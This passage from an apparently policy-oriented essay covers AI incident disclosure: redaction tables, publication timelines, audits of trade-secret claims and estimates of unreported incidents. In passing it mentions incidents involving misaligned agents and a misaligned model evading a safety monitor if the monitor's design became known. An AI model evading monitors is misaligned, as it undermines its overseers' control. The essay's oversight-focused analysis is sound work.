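| Failed safeguard | March 5 | March 5 for the exposed login token | March 6 for the type of proxy and the workaround; March 25 for the product name | March 25, once users can install the fix |
| Root cause | March 5 as a first theory; May 4 for the findings | May 4, in general terms | May 4, in general terms | May 18, in general terms; exact scoring rule refused as a trade secret |
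| Logs | March 7, at Northfield's offices | March 6 for entries about Marlow's systems; the rest refused because they don't concern Marlow | Refused: they reveal how Northfield designs its tests | May 18 for short excerpts; the rest refused because they contain passwords, personal data and test designs |
| Training method | May 4, at Northfield's offices | Refused: Marlow doesn't need it to protect itself | Refused: trade secret | May 18 for a one-sentence description; details refused as a trade secret |

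Marlow gets the facts it needs on the same day as the government, without waiting for the investigation to finish. It also gets the log entries about its systems, so it can compare them with its own records. If Marlow later sues Northfield, a court can decide whether Marlow should see more.

The public notice on March 18 would name Northfield. Other developers may already have guessed who sent the March 6 warning, but voters can't judge a company without knowing which one it is. Marlow did nothing to cause the incident, so it should be able to stay anonymous unless its customers or the public need its name to protect themselves.

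Whether to publish the model's name is harder to decide. A competitor would learn very little from "Heron-3" except that the model exists, which Northfield may not want to announce yet. The notice of March 18 could refer to "an unreleased Northfield model". After May 18, researchers would need the real name to see whether the same model was involved in other incidents.

Trade secrecy accounts for only a few of the refusals in the table, mostly in the last three rows. Security and privacy account for several more, and the rest apply to people who have no use for the information. If Northfield withheld the whole report as a trade secret, it would also hide the harm, the dates and the failed safeguard.

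### Publishing early or summarising later

Supporters of publication by default want companies to release every report and redact only what meets a narrow test. Their best evidence comes from 2026, when, according to CNA, OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders had reported them. Legislators in several countries were writing AI laws at the time and couldn't take account of incidents they hadn't heard about.

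Others prefer to keep reports confidential at first and publish summaries later. In the Medicare case, the portal's flaw could still be exploited until September 15, so an announcement in August could have done harm. Early statements also contained errors, including OpenAI's statement about the credentials, and the public tends to remember a first account better than a correction.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider the closely related problem of what companies can safely reveal about the models they use for their own research, coding and testing. They conclude that a company can handle most of the risks of disclosure by publishing a general account and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For example, it can tell the public that it monitors its agents but keep the monitor's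 design confidential, since a misaligned model could use the design to evade the monitor.

They would start with four disclosures that they consider valuable and not very burdensome:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models;
- which safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews, and how.

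A company that had published these answers before an incident would find it harder to claim afterwards that a safeguard's existence was a trade secret. The public could also compare the promised safeguards with the ones that failed.

Charnock and colleagues recognise that companies under pressure to publish may avoid examining their own practices too closely. This danger is one reason to keep early drafts and unproven theories confidential. But Charnock and colleagues leave companies to decide, for now, which details to publish and which to give only to regulators. The German wiki case shows the weakness of that arrangement. OpenAI had a reason for its silence, but nobody outside the company could question that reason until Reuters reported the story.

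A short confidential period with a fixed end seems better than either indefinite secrecy or immediate publication. The company would tell the government within 72 hours and affected parties as soon as it could identify them. It would publish a basic notice within two weeks of discovery and a redacted final report when the investigation ended. Only a named official could postpone publication, for a stated reason such as an unpatched flaw, and for no more than 30 days at a time.

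Under this rule, Services Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by August 15 instead of September 10. Even if it had again taken five days to shut the portal, it would have done so by August 20. OpenAI's public notice would have been due on August 26, about four weeks before Albanese's announcement. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI found the breach.

Annual summaries should supplement the separate notices, because they help researchers in a way the notices can't. They should record the same facts about every case: the type of event, the harm, the kind of safeguard that failed, and the dates of the event, its discovery and the first report. Vetted researchers could then look for combinations that a table of totals would hide, such as one type of safeguard failing mainly in long training runs.

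### Finding excessive redactions

A company that has to justify each redaction could still write "trade secret" beside every embarrassing passage. SB 53 requires the company to keep the full text for five years but doesn't require anyone to routinely compare it with the published version. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the company's systems.

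Random checks would make it risky for a company to redact passages without good reason. Suppose a company has redacted 200 passages, 10% of them without good reason. An official who reads 20 of the redacted passages, chosen at random, has about an 89% chance of finding at least one unjustified redaction. If only 5% are unjustified, the chance is about 66%. The official can check the passages at the company's offices and publish only the number of redactions checked and the number overturned. A company with a poor result would have to submit the whole document for review.

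Outsiders can look for signs that a redaction may be unjustified without seeing the redacted text. The simplest sign is that the company has already published the information elsewhere, perhaps in a technical report or a filing in another country. Another is that competitors don't seem to need the same redaction. If three developers describe in general terms how they monitor their agents and a fourth calls its own description a trade secret, the fourth should explain why its case is different. A redaction made for security reasons is also suspicious if it remains after users have installed the fix.

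Comparing what a company told different audiences can reveal errors as well as secrecy. The contradiction about the Medicare credentials is visible only because ABC News obtained OpenAI's email, which others could then compare with the public statement. A regulator that receives both documents should compare them every time.

Readers of a redacted report should still be able to tell who was affected, whether the activity has stopped, what failed and what the company has changed. If they can't, the company has removed too much, even if it can defend each redaction separately.

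### Checking an empty annual total

California's first annual summary could accurately report no critical safety incidents for 2026, because state officials judged that even the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold. A reader who saw only that count might conclude that little had gone wrong that year.

To prevent this, the state should publish how many reports it received, how many came from developers and how many from the public, and how many it rejected for failing to meet the definition, with the main reasons. Each developer could also confirm in writing that it had nothing to report. Signed statements from five developers would make a reported zero more credible than silence would, and the state could take enforcement action over a false statement.

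When the official total isn't zero, researchers can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two lists. Suppose the official summary covers 12 incidents, while journalists, victims and independent researchers have found ten, and four appear on both lists. The official list includes 40% of the incidents that outsiders found. If it includes the same share of all incidents, the true total is about 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations.

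The estimate depends on the two lists being independent, which they rarely are. Large incidents tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. The numbers are also so small that one more shared case would cut it from 30 to 24. It is still a useful reason to question an official total that looks complete. Researchers need to know which incidents the official total includes to make the comparison, so the agency should identify those that are already public, or match the lists itself and publish the overlap.

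Companies could provide another check by publishing how many outside organisations they have notified. By the October hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving misaligned agents, far more than the number of cases it had described publicly. A regulator could ask OpenAI how many separate incidents the notices covered, and how many of those it still planned to publish. The difference between the two counts doesn't prove concealment, because one incident can affect many organisations and some may have asked for privacy.
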